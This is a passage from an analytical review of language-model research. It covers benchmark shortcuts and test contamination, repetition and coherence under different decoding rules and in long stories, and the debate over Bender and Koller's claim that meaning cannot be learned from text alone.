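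Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the other assumption becomes the right one. Each assumption was then right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helped a model choose between them. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the models they tested, but the training set had only 1,210 arguments, which is very little to learn from without the cues.

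McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, worked with much more training data. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that they generated from templates. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. When the premise really did entail the hypothesis, BERT was right at least 95% of the time. When it didn't, BERT nearly always answered "entailment" anyway:

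| What the hypothesis does | Example of a false entailment | BERT right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranges the words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 16 |
| Copies a run of words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 4 |
| Copies a whole clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 16 |

When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge", BERT got none right, though guessing would have scored 50%. Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, scoring 76%, but they made mistakes about equally often whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they were not following the same rule as BERT.

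McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure on HANS mostly to its training data. MultiNLI contains 2,158 items that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that break it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise, so a model could get them right using the "not" shortcut. Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but very few of its training items required it to. When they added 30,000 new items built like those in HANS, about 8% of the training set, BERT scored close to 100%. It did less well on templates they had held back, and got some of them entirely wrong, so it had partly learned the templates themselves.

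These results give more reason to doubt the scores than the models. McCoy and colleagues predicted that any crowdsourced dataset of this kind would encourage shortcuts in a learner without strong built-in knowledge of grammar, but they did not claim that a larger model would fail in the same way.

### Why the usual test could not reveal it

Linzen explained in May 2020 how models could score well by relying on such shortcuts. Researchers normally collect one set of items and split it at random into training and test sets. The crowdworkers' habits therefore appear equally in both, so a model that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction can still do well on the test. He also thought that comparing model and human scores was arguably unfair to people, who have not first studied hundreds of thousands of examples containing those habits.

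A high score on a matched test therefore doesn't show by itself how the model earned it. Showing that T5 earned its 88.9 on SuperGLUE through shortcuts would require an experiment like Niven and Kao's on each of the eight tasks.

Linzen proposed that experts write test sets that are hard to solve by shortcuts, and that nobody fine-tune models on the benchmark itself. He also wanted to reward models that learn a task from very few examples. He separately objected that models were trained on far more text than any child hears. GPT-3, published the same month, could learn tasks from very few examples, but it achieved this through a very large increase in scale, which Linzen had not recommended.

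### Negation without fine-tuning

The shortcuts described so far are ones BERT learned during fine-tuning. Tests of the pretrained model alone are more relevant to scaling, because proponents of scaling wanted to enlarge pretraining.

Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) borrowed materials from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. For sentences like "A robin is a ___", BERT assigned a higher probability to the true category than to a false one every time. For sentences like "A robin is not a ___", it preferred the false completion every time, ranking "bird" above a word that would have made the sentence true. It is doubtful that this measures understanding. One true completion was that a hammer is not an insect, which hardly anybody writes, so a perfect predictor of ordinary text might fail that item too. On more natural sentences, such as one saying that smokers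 find quitting "isn't very" easy, BERT's large version chose the true completion every time. That set had only 16 items, but it suggests that BERT handled negation better where people actually use it.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a far larger scale by inserting "not" into tens of thousands of factual sentences, each with a missing word. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group of facts, adding "not" left the large version's first choice unchanged 45% of the time. Kassner and Schütze suggested that further changes to the architecture seemed necessary, but in one of their own experiments the same architecture succeeded once the training task required it to attend to "not". They pretrained a BERT on invented sentences, half of them negated, and it could not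 work out new negated facts. When they fine-tuned it to label sentences true or false, it got every new one right.

### Whether more pretraining reduced the reliance on cues

Some evidence that scale helped had already appeared in December 2019. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a model of the same design that Facebook had trained more carefully on ten times as much text. On questions such as whether a 21-year-old is older or younger than a 35-year-old, BERT's large version was right half the time, which is chance, while RoBERTa was right 98% of the time without any fine-tuning. RoBERTa's skill was fragile, though. It could also compare years of birth, but its accuracy fell to 12% when the birth years were replaced with numbers that looked like ages. Every model failed on four of the eight kinds of reasoning tested.

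In July 2020, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the usual data and tested them on HANS (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*). They also fine-tuned models to recognise questions with the same meaning and tested them on PAWS, which pairs questions that use the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

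| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pretraining | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

HANS scores rise with model size and the amount of pretraining text, while PAWS scores hardly change. Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to the few hundred MultiNLI items that break the overlap rule. When they removed such items from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell back almost to chance, but removing the same number of random items did not hurt their scores. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some in the training data. PAWS sentences are longer and more complicated, and Tu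 and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few counterexamples of that kind.

In October 2020, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea more directly in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned models on sentences that two rules could sort equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Models pretrained on between a million and a billion words could often learn the grammatical rule when no other rule would work, but when either would work, they generally followed the superficial one. RoBERTa's base version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule fairly regularly.

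This is the best evidence from 2020 that scaling could reduce the fault itself, though it rests on a single model at the top of the range. It also shows that the improvement was slow. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining on ever more text would probably continue to help, and that there should be a way to get the same benefit from less text.

The overlap rule may also matter less in ordinary text than it does on HANS. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa-large scored 99.9% on HANS items where the rule gives the right answer and 56.2% where it gives the wrong one, a gap of 43.7 points. On comparable subsets of MultiNLI, the gap was 3.5 points.

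### Models that work from a prompt

The objection does not carry over directly from BERT to GPT-3, because a model that sees sixteen examples in a prompt has little chance of learning that "not" goes with contradiction in MultiNLI. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a newer version of GPT-3 and sixteen randomly chosen MultiNLI examples. The model scored 77.6% on MultiNLI and 75.3% on HANS, a drop of 2.3 points, compared with 12 for RoBERTa-large.

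That comparison makes GPT-3 look better than it should, because RoBERTa scored higher on HANS, at 77.1%. GPT-3 had a smaller drop because it started with a lower score on MultiNLI. The scores are also not on the same scale, since MultiNLI has three labels and HANS has two. The PAWS result is much more convincing. GPT-3 scored 73.7%, while the fine-tuned models in the table above all scored around 40%.

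Prompted models can still pick up shortcuts, sometimes from very few examples. In another experiment by Si and colleagues, GPT-3 answered questions about people, some of which could not be answered from the text. With eight varied examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 76.0% of the answerable questions. When all eight examples were unanswerable questions, with replies saying so, its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 13.2%. *DecodingTrust* (2023) added HANS-style patterns to prompts and found that they misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4, though one pattern made GPT-4's answers completely one-sided.

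A benchmark can also contain cues that need no learning. In *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) gave a 7-billion-parameter model multiple-choice tests of common sense with the questions hidden, and had it choose the most probable answer. It beat chance by more than 21 points on PIQA, which offers two ways of doing a household task, and by more than 26 on HellaSwag. On two other tests it did no better than guessing. Some of this may be real knowledge, since a method can be implausible whatever the task. Even so, a correct answer that the model could choose without seeing the question is not evidence that it understood the question. Li and colleagues recommended reporting this answer-only score alongside the usual one, which the GPT-3 paper had not done.

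### The tests since then, and leaked answers

Recent papers still find the old shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT's base version, with standard fine-tuning, scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items in which rearranged words suggest the wrong answer. A training method designed to discount shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", much as they were in 2018. These results come from small models and old data, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but they confirm that McCoy and colleagues' finding was not a fluke.

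Replacing the crowdworkers with language models hasn't solved the problem either. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers given only the hypothesis also do well on items written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's items does better on another model's items than on those written by people, so different models seem to produce items with similar patterns.

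Models trained on the web have a more direct shortcut because they may have already read the test items. This is a stronger form of Linzen's problem, and neither balancing the cues nor hiding the question will reveal it. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's training text contained almost all of the Children's Book Test, on which GPT-2 had set a record, along with four Wikipedia datasets used to measure text prediction. Their main remaining measure of prediction was Penn Treebank, which was old enough to avoid this overlap. PIQA was one of two benchmarks they marked as doubtful, so it had a possible leak as well as the answer-only problem that Li and colleagues found.

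Searching for copied test items does not reveal whether a model trained on many other worked examples of the same task. If it did, its score no longer shows that it can do the task from a few examples in a prompt. *Task Contamination* (2023) raises this doubt about the later versions of GPT-3. On RTE, an older test of entailment, the original model scored 50.5%, slightly below the score from always giving the more common answer, and three successive versions scored 65.0%, 83.4% and 85.6%. The later models may have improved at reading, or OpenAI may have trained them on tasks like this one. The scores fit either explanation, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to find out.

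Changing the questions is a better check. Si and colleagues tested models on yes-or-no questions that experts had edited just enough to reverse the right answer. A model that had memorised the original question, or relied on its general wording, would tend to repeat the old answer. The fine-tuned RoBERTa's score fell from 86.1% to 71.1% on the edited questions, and GPT-3's fell from 85.5% to 80.0%. So memory and surface cues can explain only a modest part of GPT-3's score on that test, and a smaller part than of RoBERTa's.

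Problems written after a model's training has ended are safer still, which is one reason the Olympiad medals are harder to attribute to shortcuts than a record on an old benchmark. The critics of 2019 were right that a high score needs this kind of support, and it still does, even as models have improved. If a developer reports 90% on a public multiple-choice test without the answer-only score or any results on altered questions, readers can't tell whether the score reflects ability or a shortcut.

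## Repetition and loss of coherence in long texts

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly require a label, a missing word or a short answer. Writing a page is harder because each chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues, so one odd choice can spoil the rest. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, as Marcus granted, but over several paragraphs it tended to drift off its subject and repeat or contradict itself.

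Published samples were a poor guide to how often models repeated themselves or lost coherence, because people had selected them. For The Economist's *How to respond to climate change, if you are an algorithm*, journalists had GPT-2 generate six texts of about 400 words each, then combined most of three of them and cut a paragraph. Readers saw less than half of the output, and they could not judge whether GPT-2 could sustain an argument for 1,000 words, because each text it generated was only about 400 words long.

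### How a program turns probabilities into text

A decoding rule turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Suppose the text so far is "The whale swam towards the" and the vocabulary has five words. The table shows each word's chance of coming next under five decoding rules.

| Word | Greedy | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
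| shore | 100% | 40% | 54% | 57% | 42% |
| boat | 0 | 30% | 30% | 43% | 31% |
| reef | 0 | 20% | 14% | 0 | 21% |
| light | 0 | 6% | 1% | 0 | 6% |
| invoice | 0 | 4% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

- Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest word.
- Plain sampling picks words at random according to the model's own probabilities, so "invoice" turns up once in 25 tries.
- Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which favours the likelier words. At zero, the setting in many of Marcus and Davis's tests, it becomes greedy decoding.
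- Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest words and rescales. "Shore" rises to 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. The first three words reach only 0.90, so "light" gets in as well.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and compares their total probabilities, so it looks further ahead than greedy decoding. Suppose the next word could be "shore", with a probability of 0.4, or "boat", with a probability of 0.3. The likeliest word after "shore" has a probability of 0.3, and the likeliest after "boat" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "shore" and ends up with a pair of words whose probability is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A beam search that keeps two texts finds the pair starting with "boat", whose probability is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

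### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used the same model throughout and changed only the rule for choosing each token. They gave the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 the openings of web pages held back from its training, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each rule. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text.

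| Source of the text | Stuck in a loop (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28 | 12.4 |
| Greedy | 73.66 | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 28.94 | 1.5 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86 | 3.5 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78 | 6.9 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28 | 13.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.1 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22 | 22.7 |

GPT-2 got stuck repeating itself in almost three quarters of its passages under one rule for choosing words, and almost never under another. When it used beam search to continue a news story about talking unicorns, it named one Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made GPT-2 assign a higher probability to the next one, so a loop got harder to leave the longer it ran. Wider beams produced fewer loops, but largely because they produced shorter texts. With 64 or more candidate texts in the beam,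 both of the larger versions of GPT-2 stopped as soon as the prompt ended.

Holtzman and colleagues thought it unlikely that training larger models in the usual way would solve the repetition problem. A biased coin illustrates the difficulty. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of ten flips is ten heads, yet this happens in only about 0.6% of attempts. Even a perfect model of the coin would assign ten heads the highest probability. In the same way, a perfect model of English might assign its highest probability to a dull text that nobody would write. They suggested that human writing keeps departing from the most likely word because people avoid stating the obvious. This was a sound reason to stop searching for the most likely text but a weak argument against scaling, since changing the decoding rule removed nearly all the loops from an existing model.

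Plain sampling hardly ever looped, but it produced nonsense, such as Bolivian cattle that talk about lunch in its continuation of the unicorn story. This time the fault was in the model, because text sampled from perfect probabilities would have had about the same perplexity as human text, while GPT-2's sampled text had 22.7 against 12.4. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and GPT-2 gave them too much probability in total. If the unsuitable ones had a combined probability of just 1% at each step, a 200-token passage would avoid them all only about 13% of the time.

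Top-k and nucleus sampling both discard these unlikely tokens. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, even though some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable words and others only one or two, while nucleus sampling adjusts the number to the context. To compare quality, Holtzman and colleagues had 20 people rate each of 200 passages per decoding method, then combined the ratings with the model's probabilities into one score for how closely the text resembled human writing. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94 and plain sampling scored 0.67. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur in that context.

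Other researchers objected that a better rule only hides a fault in training. Sean Welleck and colleagues added a penalty during training for giving high probability to unwanted tokens such as repeats. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) later took the same view. It also found that sampling worked badly on tasks where the input narrowly limits the output, so sampling was a better solution for stories than for those tasks.

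### GPT-2 as a storyteller

See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, tested whether more pretraining improved stories. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, then compared it with the Fusion Model, a system designed for storytelling that had about twice as many parameters but was trained on far less text.

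GPT-2 made much better use of the prompt than the Fusion Model did. See and colleagues paired each human-written story with its real prompt and nine random ones. GPT-2 assigned the story the highest probability after the real prompt 80.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the Fusion Model and 10% for guessing. GPT-2 was also slightly better at detecting sentences out of order. Given a 15-sentence story and 14 copies, each with two neighbouring sentences swapped, it assigned the highest probability to an altered copy 2.2% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the Fusion Model.

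However, it was almost as repetitive, despite training on 45 times as much text. With top-k sampling and a small k, both models used far fewer different words than people. When See and colleagues sampled from the full probability distribution, both came close to the human rate of repetition. This counts against the idea that training had taught the models to repeat themselves too much, at least in 150-word stories.

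See and colleagues concluded that more training data alone was unlikely to fix repetition, and that fixing it would not make the stories good. With a large k, which lets the model sample from more candidate words and reduces repetition, GPT-2 still wrote about the Queen of England meeting someone while a plane sat idle "at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night". They thought real progress would come from better reasoning, knowledge and planning. They had no human ratings to support this, and they acknowledged that larger versions of GPT-2 might do better.

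### Short context windows and distant words

A language model can use only a limited stretch of text at a time, called its context window. GPT-2's was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Once a story was longer than that, its opening could no longer directly influence the next word. If the first page said that a character was an only child and nothing later repeated it, the model could give her a brother because it no longer had access to that fact. GPT-3 doubled the window to 2,048 tokens.

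The context window's limited length can't explain errors in short passages, though. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' 200-token samples, a report about stranded whales turned into one about birds, even with nucleus sampling. The text about whales was still well inside the window, but it had too little effect on the later words.

*Coherence boosting* (2021) measured this weakness by correcting for it. The method runs the model twice, once on the whole passage and once on only the last few words, and favours words that the longer context makes more probable:

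score(word) = (1 + α) × log p(word | whole passage) − α × log p(word | last few words)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives "door" a probability of 0.30 and "Anna" 0.02 based on only the last few words, but 0.25 and 0.20 based on the whole passage. It would normally choose "door". With α = 0.5, "door" scores −1.48 and "Anna" scores −0.46, so the program chooses "Anna", which the earlier text supports.

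On LAMBADA, where the last word depends on the wider passage, this correction raised accuracy from 64.3% to 77.5% for the largest GPT-2 and from 81.5% to 88.6% for GPT-3, with no further training. The models had evidently learned something about distant words but gave it too little weight. Scale helped, since GPT-3 without the correction beat GPT-2 with it. But the correction removed a little over a third of both models' errors, so GPT-3 still made errors of this kind, though fewer of them.

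### GPT-3's news articles

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website Newser and had eight GPT-3 models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. The prompt also contained three earlier news articles, because GPT-3 otherwise often treated a headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. About 80 Americans per model judged whether each article came from a person or a machine.

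When people tried to tell GPT-3's articles from human-written ones, they were right 76% of the time with the 125-million-parameter model, between 60% and 68% with the next five sizes, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% with the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model that had extra randomness. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, they were again right 52% of the time with the largest GPT-3.

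All eight models had the same training text and prompts, so this is good evidence that scale alone made short articles more convincing. It is weaker evidence that the articles made sense, because the participants were ordinary readers rather than fact-checkers, and 500 words fitted easily into GPT-3's context window. In the article that participants most often recognized as machine-written, with 61% answering correctly, a television host told an actor three times in a row that he could change his mind. Brown and colleagues had listed this sort of repetition among GPT-3's faults.

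### Stories and books in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now look for contradictions in texts that would have overflowed GPT-2's window many times. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave language models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A typical error is a hospital patient whose file gives his name as Michael Johnson and whose identity card says Robert Wilson. These are some of the results:

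| Model | Average length (words) | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 averaged one contradiction for every eleven stories. It also did better than two systems that write in several planned stages, which scored 0.67 and 1.03. However, another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checked the stories, so the figures exclude any contradictions it missed.

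The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. If GPT-5's rate held, a 90,000-word novel would contain about one detectable contradiction. But *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long, so the rate doesn't always hold. Short tests still miss many contradictions. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), groups of AI agents developed a story over 20 steps. Stopping at step 10 would have missed 56% of the contradictions from the leading models and 37% of those from a group of Qwen models. At a steady rate, half would come after step 10, so the leading models did only slightly worse in the second half. Some runs broke down for technical reasons, which may have hidden later contradictions.

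Whole books are harder to judge. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models write 325 books averaging 49,000 words. Volunteers read one book from each model and rated coherence at 4.3 out of 5 for sampled passages and 3.8 for whole books. This fits the old pattern of text being more coherent locally than overall, but the raters often disagreed and ten books is a very small sample. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) reports a coherence score of 4.45 for machine-written books in several languages, but that score also comes from sampled passages, which can't show whether a book's ending fits its beginning.

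The models in Shetty and colleagues' test had context windows of 131,000 to about a million tokens, enough to hold an entire book of that length. Even so, the program had each model write an outline first and then the book one segment at a time, and it supplied the outline, the previous segment and a running summary at every step. The books' coherence is therefore partly due to that procedure, and the ratings don't show how well a model would do if it kept writing without these aids.

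People still do better on at least one shorter task. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison of stories that crowdworkers and five models, including Claude 4.5, wrote about film clips. The human stories scored higher on combined coherence and on four of its five components. The task also required understanding the clips, so the models' poor vision may explain some of the gap. The human stories also had substantially higher perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues found the same difference in 2019 between human writing and GPT-2's most likely text.

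## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

In July 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. Better training or a better decoding rule might fix any of the faults described so far, but neither could meet this objection. Bender and Koller were responding to researchers and journalists who wrote that BERT "understands" sentences. They did not forecast that benchmark scores would stop rising, and they thought large language models might well become components of a system that does understand.

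### Form, meaning and communicative intent

Bender and Koller call the observable side of language its form. This includes marks on a page, bytes of text and movements of the mouth or hands. A speaker's communicative intent is what the speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it lies outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window. An intent can also concern an abstract or imaginary world, such as a bank account or a computer's file system. Meaning is then a relation between the two, which they write as a set of pairs:

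M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pair (e, i) whenever a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

The same words can serve many intents. "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut the window. Bender and Koller therefore add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same in every context. A listener works out s from the words, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent i. Conventional meanings also connect to things outside language, because it must be possible to check a sentence against some model of the world.

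Bender and Koller argued that a language model's training text contains many expressions but no communicative intents or conventional meanings. They concluded that there is "not sufficient signal" to learn how expressions relate to either, however much text the model is trained on. They compared the model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

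By definition, a text-only learner never observes the pairs in M. It might still be able to infer them, since learners often infer things not stated in their data. Bender and Koller argued that it can't, mostly using thought experiments, but they also cited research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. These findings suggest that children need interaction, but they are weak evidence about a program that learns very differently.

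### The octopus test

In the best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who has never seen the islands, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and learns to predict how B will reply. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller consider three conversations:

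- Small talk: O can probably keep this up, because the replies only have to fit the messages before them.
- A coconut catapult: A sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept this, because she assumes that whoever wrote it meant something.
- A bear: A is running from an angry bear, has only a couple of sticks, and asks how to make a weapon. Here they expect O to fail.

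Bender and Koller's argument goes further than the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows rule books to answer questions in Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle assumed that the answers could be perfect, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system that learned only from text would eventually give bad ones.

In December 2019, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with a plea for help from someone chased by a bear and armed only with sticks. One of its five continuations advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another recommended placing the sticks over one's head. When they had it complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

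That is the easiest forecast in the paper to check, and it was already false when the paper appeared. By May, GPT-3, trained only to predict text, was adding two-digit numbers without error. Bender and Koller had described arithmetic as an external world that a system must map language onto. Either they were right and GPT-3 had learned something about an external world from text, or they were wrong and arithmetic was a poor test of their claim.

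The bear example gave a less clear result. Gwern ran the prompts on GPT-3 and, after some adjustment, got sensible advice. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, replied that GPT-3's training text almost certainly included official guidance on wild animals. Bender and Koller had wanted a situation that required invention, not recall of existing advice. Gwern's need to adjust the prompts also supported their argument somewhat, since A would have no time to rephrase her question.

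Michael thought that people who tried to solve the octopus's problems had missed the point. Bender had written in the conference's online chat that the story was meant to show what was missing from O's input, and that the question wasn't really whether O could fool A. But Koller agreed in the same chat that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner of form. The paper also predicts that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

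This prediction is almost impossible to refute because it doesn't specify the test or the time allowed. When a model passes one test, a critic can always call for a more sensitive one. Michael warned against dismissing all evidence in this way, but also against taking fluent text as a sign of understanding, as people had done even with ELIZA.

### Java programs and unlinked photographs

Bender and Koller added two narrower cases. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It sees no sample inputs or outputs, and must then run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller themselves called both tests "ridiculous", but they wanted readers to notice that a model would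 fail because its training data leave out what the test requires.

Unit tests, short checks that a program works, weakened the Java case because programmers include them in their code. For example, the line assertEquals(square(4), 16) checks that a function called "square" turns 4 into 16. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from such lines, but argued that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them. That would give it "partial grounding", meaning some connection to something outside the text.

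Michael answered that the model needs no special mechanism. Predicting what comes after "square(4)" requires working out what the function does with 4, and every correct prediction lowers the model's loss. Code also provides weaker evidence, since programmers nearly always pick items from a list using positions that exist, which limits the possible results of the arithmetic that computes those positions. Michael's reply seems right, and it applies beyond Java. Ordinary web text contains many worked sums, error messages and descriptions of pictures. The thought experiments exclude most evidence of this kind, but their conclusion is supposed to cover BERT and GPT-2, whose training text was not filtered this way.

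The photograph case looks safer, since a model that can't receive pictures can't count the dogs in one. But a model that has both text and pictures might be able to count them without any labels. Bender and Koller discussed a comparable case, in which researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. One method, cited in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), matches words across the two languages by comparing how the words in each language relate to one another. If "dog" is related to "cat", "bone" and "bark" in English much as "Hund" is related to three German words, the program can pair "dog" with "Hund".

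Bender and Koller accepted that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. Translation therefore can't test their claim, because either result would be compatible with it.

The same kind of matching could in principle connect words to photographs, if things in pictures are related to each other much as words are. But it might not give a unique answer. For example, a range of colours and its mirror image can have the same internal relations, in which case the learner would need at least one labelled picture to choose between them.

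### How much meaning text can supply

Bender and Koller conceded a good deal in their paper. They exempted models trained on reading comprehension or natural language inference from their argument, because a label such as "entailment" gives information beyond form. However, they cited work by Niven and Kao and by McCoy and colleagues to show that BERT had often used shortcuts on these tasks. They thought even the prompt "TL;DR:" might count as an extra signal. They also accepted that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it.

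They argued more firmly that O could not rely on memorisation, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner of form can do more than memorise. In their own story, O notices that the words "mango" and "coconut" appear in similar messages and treats them alike.

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had already described grounding as a matter of degree in April 2020. They set out five "world scopes", each giving a learner more information: a small collection of texts, the written web, perception, physical action and social life. Bender and Koller called this an exciting line of research and agreed that a learner with more kinds of information can learn more facets of meaning. That fits badly with their claim that a text-only learner cannot learn meaning at all, because if pictures and actions each add some facets, text could add some too.

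Michael used colour to ask how much O would still have to learn after the text. Suppose O knows where every colour word belongs on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but does not know what any of the colours look like. O swims ashore, and A shows O the two ends of each scale. O can now point to something lavender without ever having been shown that colour. Michael could only answer that O had learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender had acknowledged in the chat that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the patterns inside it, could in principle let a learner learn a great deal.

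Statisticians routinely do something similar with hidden Markov models, which infer an unseen state from a series of observations. For example, a program could use a record of what one commuter carried each day for a year to sort the days into two kinds without any weather data, because umbrellas and boots tend to appear together, often for several days running. Checking the weather on one of those days would then be enough to label every day as wet or dry. The program has to assume that a hidden state exists. Michael acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, but added that nearly any learning system starts with some assumptions.

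Michael did not think this refuted the objection. Text may show that two things go together without showing which causes the other, so a model could go wrong when circumstances change. Nothing in particular would lead a model to separate true claims from claims that encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers often make, either. Someone who uses it to look up facts has to make that distinction themselves, and Michael thought Bender and Koller were making this point when they tied meaning to use.

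### What a learner can prove from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the unit-test question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can ask an oracle, which is always right, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, such as whether 4 equals 2+2. The oracle gives more help than real text does, so anything that the learner can't do with the oracle is also impossible using assertions in a text. The learner must store a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can use two of these representations to tell whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

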